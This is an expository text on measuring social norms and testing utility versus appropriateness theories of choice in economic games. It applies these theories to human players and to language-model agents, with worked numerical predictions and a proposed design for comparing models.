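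First-order beliefs also fitted the choices of Krupka and Weber's 106 dictators best, but only by a small margin. Huffman and colleagues scored each method with the Akaike information criterion, a measure of model fit on which lower is better. First-order beliefs scored 417.8 and the paid coordination task 419.6, so the observed choices are about 2.5 times as likely under the better model. This is weak evidence from a single set of choices. Huffman and colleagues also fitted new weights for each method, so they didn't test whether weights from one experiment predict choices in another. They mention another comparison, by Diego Aycinena and colleagues, in which the coordination task predicted dictators' choices best.

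They advise caution about first-order beliefs when a norm is controversial. A rater who isn't rewarded for matching others may give her own opinion or the answer that makes her look good.

The exact wording seems to matter less. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, recruited 1,228 people online and varied the instructions in six ways. Some people saw constant reminders of the payment, some saw none after the instructions, and some received no payment for their ratings. The average ratings hardly changed, except that rewording the task to ask directly what most people think changed the ratings of small gifts in his first experiment, but not in his second.

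In the first experiment, only 52 percent of participants could say afterward whose beliefs they had been asked to report, so the ratings may have been robust to changes in the instructions because many people hadn't noticed them. When König-Kersting made people answer questions about the task before starting, the share who could say whose beliefs they were reporting rose to 69 percent, and the ratings still didn't differ significantly. He suggests that people's own beliefs and the social norm may coincide in the dictator game.

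His ratings ran only from −0.10 to 0.56, while other studies typically find a range from about −0.80 to 0.90. He suspects this is because he showed the actions one at a time in random order instead of in a sorted list. A narrower range would distort any prediction that uses a norm weight from another study. With Krupka and Weber's weights and ratings, the standard game should produce about five equal splits for every six dictators who keep everything. If the ratings of those two actions were 0.56 and −0.10, the same weights would predict about one equal split for every eight dictators who keep everything.

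### Personal norms and divided communities

A person may know what others expect and still disagree with it. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, measured both social and personal norms for four games: a dictator game, a dictator game with a tax, an ultimatum game, and a game in which an outsider can punish unfair players. People first rated every action online, once according to society's opinion and once according to their own, without being told that they would later play the games. About four weeks later, the same people played the games in a laboratory.

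Social norms, personal norms and money each helped to predict what participants did. In most comparisons, a model with both kinds of norms predicted better than a model with one, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The delay between the ratings and the behavior made it less likely that people were merely acting consistently with their recent answers, and the results held among those who didn't remember their ratings perfectly.

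In another condition, other people could see what the players chose. The weight on social norms rose in two of the four games and in the four games taken together, while the weight on personal norms stayed about the same. A norm weight is therefore unlikely to be constant across situations. A theorist can account for this by claiming in advance that the weight on social norms rises when others are watching. If she mentions the audience only after seeing an unusually generous choice, she is adjusting the weight to fit the behavior, which a constant weight was supposed to prevent.

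People also differ in how much they care about norms. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, developed a measure of this sensitivity with money at stake and related it to behavior in public-goods, trust, dictator and ultimatum games. They think differences in sensitivity explain much of why people behave differently in the same game. A separate measure of sensitivity lets a theorist estimate γ before observing the behavior to be explained, just as the raters' judgments let her estimate N. Without one, she can call anyone who shares norm-sensitive and anyone who doesn't norm-insensitive, so no individual's choice could count against the theory.

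Measured norms are harder to apply when a community disagrees. In the bully version, 36 percent of Krupka and Weber's raters marked giving away all of the $5 as very inappropriate, while 38 percent marked it as very appropriate. The average rating, 0.04, looks like indifference even though many raters had strong opinions on both sides. Charness and colleagues report evidence of more than one norm even in the ordinary dictator game. They describe newer methods in which raters predict the whole distribution of opinions, which would distinguish a divided community from an indifferent one.

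A researcher can also find a norm where none exists. If the rating scale has no neutral option, a rater who thinks nobody cares about an action still has to call it appropriate or inappropriate. The researcher can check for this by including pairs of actions whose difference should matter to no one, such as putting the money in a blue or a white envelope. If raters agree that one of these is more appropriate, she should be wary of similar agreement about the actions she wants to study.

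### Choices that let the theory stretch again

A theorist who has measured a norm can still adjust her prediction in several ways:

| Choice | How it can change the prediction | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ratings | Students matching Americans rate tipping differently from students matching people at home | The community, and why the agent belongs to it |
| Mean or mode | Giving away everything in the bully version scores 0.04 by the mean and 1 by the most common mark | The formula |
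| Wording | Asking what is "fair" may suggest rewards in proportion to effort, while "appropriate" may not | The exact question |
| Presentation | Showing actions one at a time may narrow the range of ratings | The same layout for every game |
| Norm weight | A new weight for each game can absorb changes that the ratings don't predict | One weight, or a rule for how it changes |

Some of these choices mattered little in practice. Krupka and Weber report that their main analysis holds when they use the median rating instead of the mean. But a theorist who is free to try every combination and report the best model can fit far more results than that model could fit alone.

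The choice of community deserves the most care. Krupka and Weber (2008), in a working-paper version of *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, propose giving each group its own ratings, and argue that a group's norms are likely to affect only people who see themselves as members. This restriction is useful if the researcher asks people which groups they belong to before observing their behavior. If she infers membership from their behavior, she can explain a dictator who keeps everything by assigning him to a group that approves of it.

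### When the same model rates and plays

To apply the procedure to the Prisoner's Dilemma in the running example, suppose human raters score cooperating 1.4 higher than defecting in the friends frame and 0.2 higher in the business frame, and earlier games showed that the language model will give up 1.5 points for each unit of appropriateness. The difference in appropriateness is then worth 2.1 points with a friend and 0.3 with a business partner. Cooperating earns the model 2 points less than defecting if the other player cooperates and 1 point less if the other player defects. The model should therefore favor cooperating with the friend and defecting against the business partner, whatever it expects the other player to do. If raters score cooperating 0.5 higher than defecting when the players are from rival teams, the model should favor defecting there too, because the difference is worth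 only 0.75 points, less than the model would lose by cooperating.

Asking the model itself for the ratings would be cheaper, but agreement between its ratings and its choices would be poor evidence, because the same network weights produce both. If the model learned from many stories in which friends help each other, those stories could lead it both to call cooperation appropriate and to cooperate, even if judgments of appropriateness play no part in how it chooses. And if it gives its ratings in the same conversation in which it plays, it may make whichever comes second consistent with what it has already written.

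Asking the model 200 times measures its tendency more precisely, but doesn't replace asking 200 separate raters, because any quirk that affects the model's choices can also affect all 200 ratings. Telling it to match the most common rating doesn't solve this problem, although the researcher can check its guesses against human ratings. For famous games, even a good match may mean little, because Krupka and Weber's ratings have been public for years and the model may have learned them in training.

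The simplest remedy is to use human raters, who don't share the model's weights. Their ratings may still resemble the model's judgments, because people wrote much of the text it learned from, but they can't be copies of its choices. If human raters are too expensive, the researcher can collect the model's ratings in a separate conversation with no record of the game. This stops the model from copying its earlier answers, but not from drawing on the same associations. The researcher might also use a different model as the rater, though models trained on similar text can share those associations.

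In either case she should save the ratings, the formula and the norm weight before the model plays. This prevents her from changing the question, the community or the weight once she knows what the model did, but it doesn't make the ratings independent of the choices.

She has to change the norm to find out whether it affects the choice. She could write a paragraph about a community in which friends consider it an insult to go easy on each other in games, and show it to human raters to check that they now rate defecting above cooperating. The model then reads the same paragraph and plays a friend for the same points. If appropriateness drives its choice, it should cooperate less than it did without the paragraph. If it cooperates just as often, she can ask it in a separate conversation what this community would think of each action. A correct answer would make it unlikely that the model kept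 cooperating because it misunderstood the norm.

A fall in cooperation would still be ambiguous, because the model might have treated the paragraph as an order to defect. A second version can help separate the two explanations. It keeps the paragraph but adds that the model and its friend come from a different community, where friends are expected to share. If Krupka and Weber are right about membership, the first community's norms should now have little effect, so cooperation should recover. A model that was only reacting to the word "insult" would keep defecting.

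### Norms for a model acting on someone's behalf

Human raters also need to know who is acting. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used the coordination task to test whether people apply the same norms to a person and to a language model that decides for a person. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated the 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. About half read that a person chose the division, and the others read that the person had delegated the decision to a language model.

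Raters judged an equal split the most appropriate action in both cases. But they judged eight of the 11 divisions less appropriate when the model made them. The equal split scored about 0.20 lower, and keeping everything scored about 0.10 lower. Ratings of the three most generous divisions did not clearly differ.

In the norm-weight model, lowering every rating by the same amount changes no choice, because only the differences between actions' ratings affect what people choose. Here the equal split's lead over keeping everything shrank by about 0.10, which is worth less than 30 cents in a $10 game at the weights from Krupka and Weber's own experiment. The lower ratings may matter more for someone deciding whether to delegate, but the participants were not asked to rate that decision.

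Still, the ratings depend on who is acting, so a researcher must choose between two sets of norms before predicting a language model's choices. She could use the norms for people, because the model learned mostly from text about people, or the norms for models acting on someone's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou asked people what they consider appropriate but didn't have any models play, so their results don't show which set would better predict a model's choices.

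Their second experiment, with 1,505 people in the United States, concerned the ultimatum game. Raters found it about as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to reject it. They found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer when a model had made it than when a person had, but they rated rejecting an offer of more than half 0.12 to 0.17 higher when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model shouldn't be too generous with the money of the person it represents.

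These ratings don't match what people did in an earlier experiment by Debanjan Borthakur and colleagues. Participants were more likely to reject low offers from an AI agent than from a person, and less likely to reject high ones. A norm model using the 2026 ratings and a fixed norm weight would have predicted no difference for low offers and slightly more rejections of the AI's high offers. But the earlier experiment used repeated rounds, while the raters judged a single round. To settle whether the norm model has failed here, researchers would need to collect ratings for a one-round game and then have a different group of people play it against both AI and human proposers.

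## Predictions about cooperation and conflict that could fail

In many games, a theorist can't predict what an agent will do from its utility weights and previously measured norms alone, because the best action may depend on what the other player does. If her prediction fails, she can keep the weights and norm ratings and instead change her assumptions about what the agent expected, which equilibrium the players reached, or what kind of errors they made. The failure counts against her theory only if she fixed these assumptions in advance too.

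### What the agent expects of the other player

A frame may change what a player wants or what she thinks the other player will do. Bernold et al. (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, describe these as the two dominant conjectures about framing. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested them with a Prisoner's Dilemma that they called either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. People cooperated more in the Community Game.

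The researchers then removed the players' uncertainty about each other. In one variation, only one of the two players controlled her action, so she could learn nothing from the game's name about what the other would choose. In another, the players moved in turn, so the second mover already knew what the first had done. The difference in cooperation between the two names disappeared in both variations, but it should have remained if the word "Community" made people want to cooperate.

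The inequality-averse player from Fehr and Schmidt's theory shows how beliefs alone could produce this pattern. With α and β both at 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −2.5 and defecting is worth 1. She therefore wants to do whatever the other player does, and when she has to guess, she cooperates only if she thinks the other player is more than 87.5 percent likely to cooperate. A name that raises her estimate from 80 to 90 percent changes her choice without changing her preferences. If she moves second, she already knows what the other player did, so the name doesn't affect her choice.

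An appropriateness theorist can also accommodate the result if she holds, as Bicchieri does, that people follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it, but she then has to give up the claim that the game's name alone makes cooperation appropriate, whatever the partner does. She might object that moving second changes the norm as well as the player's beliefs, because responding to a known move may bring reciprocity to mind. Separate appropriateness ratings for each version of the game would test this objection.

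A game's name doesn't always affect cooperation in the same direction. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more in a repeated dilemma called the Wall Street game than in the same dilemma called the Community game. The effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. This is weaker evidence for the role of beliefs than Ellingsen and colleagues' design, because a player who already means to contribute may report high expectations to match. But it shows why a theorist has to measure beliefs, since guessing them afterward would let her explain an effect in either direction.

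Beliefs about what the other player would do might also explain why GPT-4 cooperated with friends but not with executives in Lorè and Heydari's stories. A researcher could test this by rerunning both stories with the model moving second, after the other player has cooperated. Defecting would then gain the model exactly 2 points in either story. If it still cooperated more with friends than with executives, different expectations about the other player's move could not be the reason.

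### Which equilibrium the players reach

When two inequality-averse players of this kind meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and the theory doesn't predict which one they will reach. Goerg (2020), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator…*, describes Ellingsen and colleagues' explanation in these terms, with the game's name helping players settle on one of several equilibria. If the players move in turn, the ambiguity disappears because the second mover copies the first. A first mover who foresees this gets 3 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

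Repetition creates the same freedom even for players who care only about their own points. Suppose two agents play the running example again and again, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. Each cooperates until the other defects, and defects forever after that. Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects now gets 5 points in this round and 1 in every later one, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Constant defection is also an equilibrium for every δ, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating alone.

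If δ is 0.6, then, a theorist who assumes pure self-interest can explain both friends who always cooperate and executives who never do by saying that the pairs reached different equilibria. Her theory still rules out constant cooperation as an equilibrium when δ falls to 0.4. To predict anything about the frames, she needs a rule for choosing among equilibria. If she claims, for example, that players always reach the equilibrium that is best for both, executives should cooperate as reliably as friends at δ = 0.6.

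### Errors that fit anything

Economists often model mistakes in games with *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player follows a random utility model, choosing the action whose expected payoff plus a random error is highest. The players calculate these expected payoffs using correct beliefs about how likely the others are to choose each action. In the softmax version, a number λ multiplies the payoffs, and a larger λ means fewer mistakes.

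Quantal response equilibrium became popular because it fitted many experiments in which people departed from Nash equilibrium. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that a good fit in a single game may not be evidence for the theory. A theorist who can choose the distribution of the errors can fit any behavior in which every action has a positive probability, even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

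Their method of proof works in the running example. Suppose two agents care only about their own points, yet each cooperates 99 percent of the time. Against such a partner, cooperating earns an average of 1.99 points less than defecting. Suppose also that 99 times in 100 the error adds 2 points to the value of cooperating, and the other time it subtracts 198 points, while the value of defecting has no error. The errors average zero. Since 2 is more than 1.99, each agent cooperates whenever the error is positive, which is 99 percent of the time, as observed. The same method with other numbers fits an agent that cooperates 1 percent of the time.

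Haile and colleagues also show that giving every action's error the same distribution doesn't produce a testable prediction if the errors may be correlated. Requiring the errors to be independent as well does produce one. In a game with two actions, a player must then choose the better action at least half the time, so cooperation above 50 percent in a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma refutes the combination of these errors with pure self-interest. Haile and colleagues suggest simulating the whole range of outcomes that a set of assumptions allows in a particular game before treating a good fit as evidence for them.

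Some restrictions have failed such tests. *S Equilibrium* (2023) considers every response rule in which an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely to be chosen. In one game, the softmax rule matches people's average choices perfectly. In another, where most people chose the same action, no such rule can match the average choices.

Another approach lets the errors take any form but holds that form fixed from game to game. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) shows that under this assumption, when there are two actions, players cannot choose one less often as its expected advantage over the other grows. If 25 percent of players cooperate when cooperating earns them 1.5 points less on average than defecting, at least 25 percent must cooperate when it earns them 1 point less.

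Melo and colleagues tested this with people who played several versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's move and the other wins by not matching. The pooled data from all players rejected the hypothesis, but the individual data from more than half of them did not. This gives the theory some support as an account of individuals, but each person makes fewer choices than the whole group, so a test on one person's data is less likely to reject a false hypothesis.

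A theorist who uses the softmax rule can go further by holding λ constant across games. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) treats stable errors as the natural assumption but warns that the best-fitting λ may differ between games. It cites a game in which players chose one action 52 percent of the time. In a second game, that action could pay 32 instead of 8, and players chose it 96 percent of the time. The theorist can count both results as successes if she estimates λ separately for each game, but the second can prove her wrong if she has to use the λ from the first.

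### A worked test

Here is a test with invented numbers in which expectations and errors are no longer free. An agent plays the running example once, and the researcher tells it that a fair coin will decide the other player's move. Cooperating costs the agent 2 points if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so it costs 1.5 on average in either frame. The theorist predicts

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bΔπ + gΔN)))

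Δπ is the average payoff from cooperating minus the average payoff from defecting, which is −1.5 here, and ΔN is the rating for cooperating minus the rating for defecting. The formula is the softmax rule for two actions, with a weight b on points and a norm weight g. Suppose earlier games gave b = 1 and g = 2. Human raters, who have also read about the coin, rate cooperating 0.2 higher than defecting between business partners and 1.2 higher between friends. The sum in the formula is then −1.1 in the business frame and 0.9 in the friends frame, so the predicted cooperation rates are 25 and 71 percent.

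The researcher then triples every payoff. If the ratings don't change, the rival models predict the following cooperation rates:

| Model | Business | Friends | Friends, payoffs tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and norms (b = 1, g = 2) | 25% | 71% | 11% |
| Payoffs only (b = 1, g = 0) | 18% | 18% | 1% |
| Norms only (b = 0, g = 2) | 60% | 92% | 92% |
| Norms plus a constant lean of 1.5 toward defecting | 25% | 71% | 71% |

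Equal cooperation in the two frames would refute every model here with a positive norm weight. The payoffs-only model predicts no gap between the frames, so a large gap would refute it. But rates of 25 and 71 percent would not show that the agent cares about points, because a model that leaves out points can produce the same rates with an added constant. Tripling the payoffs would distinguish these two models, since the model with points predicts that cooperation between friends would fall to 11 percent, while the model without them predicts it would stay at 71. If it rose above 71 percent, all the models that had survived until then would fail.

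With 200 independent runs per condition, chance typically moves an observed rate by about 3 percentage points. That is small compared with the difference between 11 and 71 percent, but large enough to make the difference between 25 and 18 percent in the business frame uncertain.

The researcher has to collect the ratings again after tripling the payoffs, because people may judge it worse to betray a friend for a larger payoff. Suppose she doesn't, and the agent cooperates with friends 33 percent of the time instead of the predicted 11. The theorist can then claim that the rating difference rose from 1.2 to 1.9, which would give exactly 33 percent. New ratings would show whether it did. Even without them, the theorist couldn't explain every result. Ratings run from −1 to 1, so the difference can't exceed 2, which gives 38 percent. Cooperation well above 38 percent would refute the weights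 whatever the ratings were.

Tripling the payoffs, too, tests the theory only if b stays fixed or changes by a rule stated beforehand. In the formula, tripled payoffs with a b of 1/3 give the same predictions as the original payoffs with a b of 1. A theorist who estimates b again after each change can therefore fit the result whether or not the agent's behavior changed. He may have a good reason to let b fall, since Krupka and Weber's estimates suggested that people give up a constant share of the money at stake to act appropriately, and b would then fall to a third when stakes triple. If he states that rule beforehand, he predicts that cooperation between friends will stay at 71 percent, and a result of 11 percent would prove him wrong.

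His prediction then matches that of the model that ignores points, so the researcher needs to change the payoffs relative to each other. She could raise only the reward for defecting against a cooperator, from 5 to 9. Cooperating would then earn an average of 3.5 points less than defecting, instead of 1.5 less. If the ratings stay the same, the model with b = 1 and g = 2 predicts 25 percent cooperation between friends, while the model that ignores points still predicts 71 percent.

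A norm can also specify an amount. For such cases, Niszczota and Antoniou use a simplified utility function that subtracts γ(c* − c)² from a person's material payoff if her contribution c is below the norm c*, and subtracts nothing otherwise. Suppose she plays a public-goods game in which each token she contributes costs her 0.7. Her best contribution falls short of the norm by 0.7/(2γ), which is 5 tokens if γ is 0.07. The model therefore predicts that she will give 10 tokens instead of 5 if her community's norm rises from 10 to 15. If the value of a token triples, the predicted shortfall triples to 15, so she will give nothing under either norm. The model also predicts that nobody will give more than the norm. If a theorist measures c* and γ beforehand, any of these predictions could fail.

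### Rejected offers and paid punishment

A theorist can apply the same weights to games of conflict, where the norm may call for harming someone. Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game offers 2 points out of 10, and raters score rejecting this offer 1.5 higher than accepting it. With b = 1 and g = 2, the sum in the formula is −2 + 3 = 1, so the responder should reject 73 percent of the time.

Inequality aversion and the norm model make different predictions when stakes grow. Under inequality aversion, a responder with an α of 0.5 rejects any offer below a quarter of the total, so she rejects 2 out of 10 and also 6 out of 30. In the norm model, losing 6 points weighs three times as much against rejection as losing 2. If the ratings stay the same, the sum falls to −3 and the rejection rate to 5 percent. A researcher who had estimated all the weights from other games could test these predictions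 against each other by running both versions.

The experimenter could also have a lottery make the offer while a person still receives the proposer's share. The responder chooses between the same two divisions of the money, so a theory in which responders care only about how much each person gets predicts the same rate of rejection. Raters may see little point in rejecting an offer that nobody chose. If they rate rejecting it 0.5 lower than accepting it, the norm model predicts that the responder will reject an offer of 2 points out of 10 only 5 percent of the time.

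Responses to offers from language models may already be evidence against inequality aversion. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people raised the lowest offer they would accept when a language model made it. If the model acts for a person who keeps the money, a theorist relying on inequality aversion would predict no change. The theorist can add a dislike of being shortchanged by a machine, but should then say how strong it is and use it to predict behavior in another game. A norm theorist who keeps the weight on appropriateness fixed would predict more rejections of the model's offers if raters judged it more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person.

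Suppose a dictator keeps all 10 points instead of sharing them with the recipient, and a bystander with 5 points can spend 1 to take 3 away from the dictator. A bystander who maximizes her own points never does this. If she is inequality-averse and compares herself only with the dictator, her utility is 5 − 5α if she does nothing and 4 − 3α if she punishes, where α is the weight she puts on having less than he does. She should therefore punish if her α is above 0.5.

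If the bystander spends 1 point to remove only 1 of the dictator's, punishing takes a point from each of them and he stays 5 points ahead. Inequality aversion therefore predicts that she won't punish, however large her α is. If raters score punishing 1 above standing by in both versions, a norm theorist predicts that she will punish 73 percent of the time in both (b = 1, g = 2). The lottery also works as a test here. If chance gave the dictator his 10 points, inequality aversion makes the same prediction as when he took them, while raters will probably disapprove of punishing him.

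Language-model agents can play these games too, though their training may interfere with the results. A model trained to avoid harming people may refuse to punish anyone, however few points it would have to give up. That result would show that the measured norm didn't predict punishment in that model. To rule out a general reluctance to harm, a researcher could also let the model give up a point to compensate the recipient, and collect ratings for that action as well. A norm theorist would have to predict the rates of both punishment and compensation with the same g.

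### Payoffs multiplied by up to a thousand

Two experiments in 2026 changed payoffs in ways close to the worked test. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, copies of the same model played 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of ten rounds each. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and asked each player to keep its total penalty low. In the basic version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator received 10. The researchers then multiplied these penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

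| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest | As penalties grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | dipped, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | rose, then leveled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | stayed high |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | rose sharply |

The prompt specified in advance that there would be ten rounds. In the last round, a player that cares only about its own penalty should defect because it has no future cooperation to protect. Both players can foresee this, so they should also defect in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. A theory that treats the penalties as the agent's whole utility therefore can't explain cooperation as another equilibrium. Unless errors or beliefs explain the cooperation, it contradicts the theory at every scale.

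Weaker theories have trouble explaining how cooperation changes as the penalties are scaled up. Cooperating in a single round adds 2 or 4 units to the agent's penalty in the basic version and 2,000 or 4,000 in the largest. If we treat each round separately and hold b fixed at any positive value, cooperation should fall as the penalties grow, whether or not norms also affect the agent's choice. It rose for Grok and GPT. If b is zero, only the norms matter, and cooperation should stay the same unless the ratings change. An appropriateness theorist can still suggest that betraying a partner looks worse when the penalties are large. To test this, she would need raters to judge the interrogation at each scale. With b = 1 and g = 2, however, no difference in ratings could make up for an added penalty of 2,000.

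The experimenters list four explanations that fit parts of the data. Parts of the prompt, such as the interrogation story and the instruction to be cooperative or selfish, stay the same as the penalties grow. Numbers below 1 may be rare in such prompts, and models split them into tokens differently. Each company's training may have affected its models differently. The models may also have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes.

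The effect of telling the agent to be cooperative or selfish helps to judge the explanation based on parts of the prompt that stay constant. If larger penalties merely outweigh a fixed instruction, its effect should shrink toward zero. GPT roughly fits this prediction. At the two smallest scales, it cooperated 14 percentage points less when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish, and at larger scales it behaved about the same under both instructions. But the effect reversed in Claude, from 22 points less cooperation to 21 points more, and in Gemini, from 46 less to 22 more, which can't happen if the penalties merely outweigh the instruction.

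The explanation based on number formats fits the finding that most of the change occurred at or below the basic scale. A researcher could test it by writing the same penalty in two ways, such as 0.02 years and about 7 days. If cooperation depended on the digits in the prompt rather than the size of the penalty, neither utility nor appropriateness, as the theorists understand them, would explain the change.

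The size of the scale effect also depended on the language of the prompt, but two of the five translations were flawed. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the model to maximize its reward. A model that sought the larger number would cooperate, because cooperating brings the larger penalty whatever the other player does. Differences in cooperation between languages are therefore poor evidence about the norms of their speakers. The flaw can't explain the whole scale effect, since four of the five models responded to scale most strongly in English.

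### Telling an agent that its opponent is similar

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found no qualitative change in models' choices when the payoffs in a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma were multiplied by 3 and by 10. Before multiplication, mutual cooperation gave each agent 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The paper mainly studied similarity between agents. Its prompts told each model to maximize its own points and said that the other agent's way of making decisions was a given percentage similar to its own.

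Eight of the nine models almost always defected when similarity was not mentioned. When Kundu and colleagues gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the similarity score was 80 percent, then fell at higher scores.

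Defecting earns an extra point whatever the other player does, so a payoff maximizer who treats the other's choice as independent of its own should ignore the score. But an agent might take its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Philosophers call this reasoning *evidential* decision theory. Under *causal* decision theory, the agent considers only what its choice brings about. Kundu and colleagues formalize the evidential idea by assuming that both players would normally defect, and that if one switches to cooperating, the other does the same with probability s. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so the agent should cooperate when s is above 50 percent.

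Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves this threshold at 50 percent, but raising the reward for mutual cooperation lowers it. The threshold is 20 percent with a reward of 5 and 10 percent with a reward of 10. When Kundu and colleagues raised what each player gained from the other's cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10 and 30 percent. An agent that followed a fixed norm about similar partners would have had no reason to start cooperating at a lower score, unless raters also judged defection more harshly when cooperation was worth more.

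This is a striking fit, but Kundu and colleagues developed their formula partly to capture these responses, so it doesn't count as a prediction. The payoffs of the running example would provide a new test. They would also reveal an expectation that the original payoffs hide. Suppose the other agent copies the choice with probability s and otherwise decides independently, cooperating with probability q. In Kundu and colleagues' game, defecting against an independent player gains 1 point whatever that player does, so q doesn't matter. In the running example it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the agent should cooperate when

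2s > (1 − s)(1 + q)

The threshold is 33 percent if the agent expects an independent player to defect and 50 percent if it expects that player to cooperate. A researcher could first ask the model for q and then find where it switches.

A utility theorist who accepts this account keeps the agent's preferences and changes an auxiliary assumption about how its beliefs depend on its choice. The theorist can't then treat GPT-5.4 mini as evidential in one game and causal in the next to fit its behavior. The written reasoning that Kundu and colleagues quote suggests a causal agent, because the model argued that both players will defect, since defection dominates and they reason alike. Claude gave the same argument for defecting at a score of 100 percent. The models' reasoning nearly always appealed to their own gain, but this is weak evidence about their motives because the prompt had told them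 to pursue it.

An appropriateness theorist can point out that some models cooperated when the score carried no information. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when random sequences matched 100 percent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. People also tend to help strangers who share their birthday, and models trained on human writing may associate the word "similar" with partnership.

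Rewording the prompt supports this reading for some models. When the prompt reported how *different* the agents were instead of how similar, with the percentages reversed to match, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0 percent difference. Gemini's choices hardly changed. Neither a fixed norm about similarity nor the evidential calculation describes all the models' choices, so a theorist should register a separate prediction for each model.

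The similarity score also affected conflict. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. If they crash, each loses 10 points. In the equilibrium where both choose at random with the same probabilities, each swerves 90 percent of the time, and most models started near that figure. A similarity score generally made them swerve more often, but at a score of 0 percent, Gemma always went straight. Some models reasoned that a completely different driver would do the opposite and swerve. Two agents who both saw that score and reasoned this way would crash. A theorist who measured only their utilities would not predict the crash, because it results entirely from their beliefs about each other.

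The two scaling experiments are consistent with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both, and its cooperation rate changed by only 8 percentage points across all ten scales in the repeated game. Kundu and colleagues would have missed a change of that size, because they collected ten answers for each combination of model and score, which gives a rate near 50 percent a standard error of about 16 points. They also only increased the payoffs, while the large changes in the repeated game happened mostly at small payoffs. If they multiplied their payoffs by 0.1 and 0.01 and collected a few hundred answers for each, the number-format explanation predicts that choices would change, while the evidential formula predicts that the threshold would stay at 50 percent.

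The payoff-scaling experimenters propose a version of their game that gives only each player's ranking of the outcomes, without numerical payoffs, but models may still use numbers. When Kundu and colleagues tried this in their own game, the models' reasoning showed that they filled in their own numbers, usually the original 0 to 3.

### Rules for a fair contest

A test between the two accounts must fix the assumptions about beliefs, equilibria and errors in both, so that neither can be adjusted to fit the results. *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma* comes closer to this than most experiments. It compared six utility functions on the same people. Each person chose a first move and a conditional second move, and stated what she believed other second movers would do.

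The stated beliefs matter because they reduce the number of records a theory allows. Each person chooses whether to cooperate or defect as first mover and in reply to each possible first move, so there are eight possible records. A person who cares only about her own payoff defects in both replies, but may cooperate first if she expects cooperation in return. Self-interest therefore allows two of the eight records, but only one once her beliefs are known, which raises Selten's index for a perfect fit from 0.75 to 0.875. The researchers found clear differences among the six functions when they scored them with a related approach, whether or not they adjusted for the number of free parameters.

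A contest between utility and appropriateness can build on this design. The organizers assign whole games, rather than individual choices, to a training set or a test set, because a theory fitted to half of an agent's choices in one game can predict the other half without explaining them. Each side estimates its weights on the training games. Before the test games are run, each side submits a predicted probability for every action in every frame, along with its ratings, beliefs, rule for choosing among equilibria and error model.

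The test games should include changes for which the accounts predict different results, such as tripled payoffs, a lottery in place of a proposer, or a punishment that takes as much from the punisher as from the person punished. Otherwise both accounts may score well just by predicting that friends cooperate. The combined model with both weights should be tested too. It fits the training games at least as well as a model that uses only one of its weights, but it can do worse on new games if the extra weight has fitted noise.

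Each model's score should be compared with two benchmarks. The simple benchmark always predicts the average cooperation rate in the training games. The flexible benchmark is a program that learns from the full text of the prompts in those games, without using any theory. Suppose the average squared error is 0.06 for the simple benchmark, 0.02 for the flexible program, 0.03 for the combined model and 0.045 for the model with norms only. The combined model then achieves 75 percent of the flexible program's improvement over the simple benchmark, and the norms-only model achieves 38 percent. If the flexible program predicts well and all the theories do badly, the agent is responding to something the theories leave out, such as the order of the options or the format of the numbers.

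With language models, the organizers can also run the same agent twice on every test prompt and compare the two sets of answers to see how much of the behavior is predictable.

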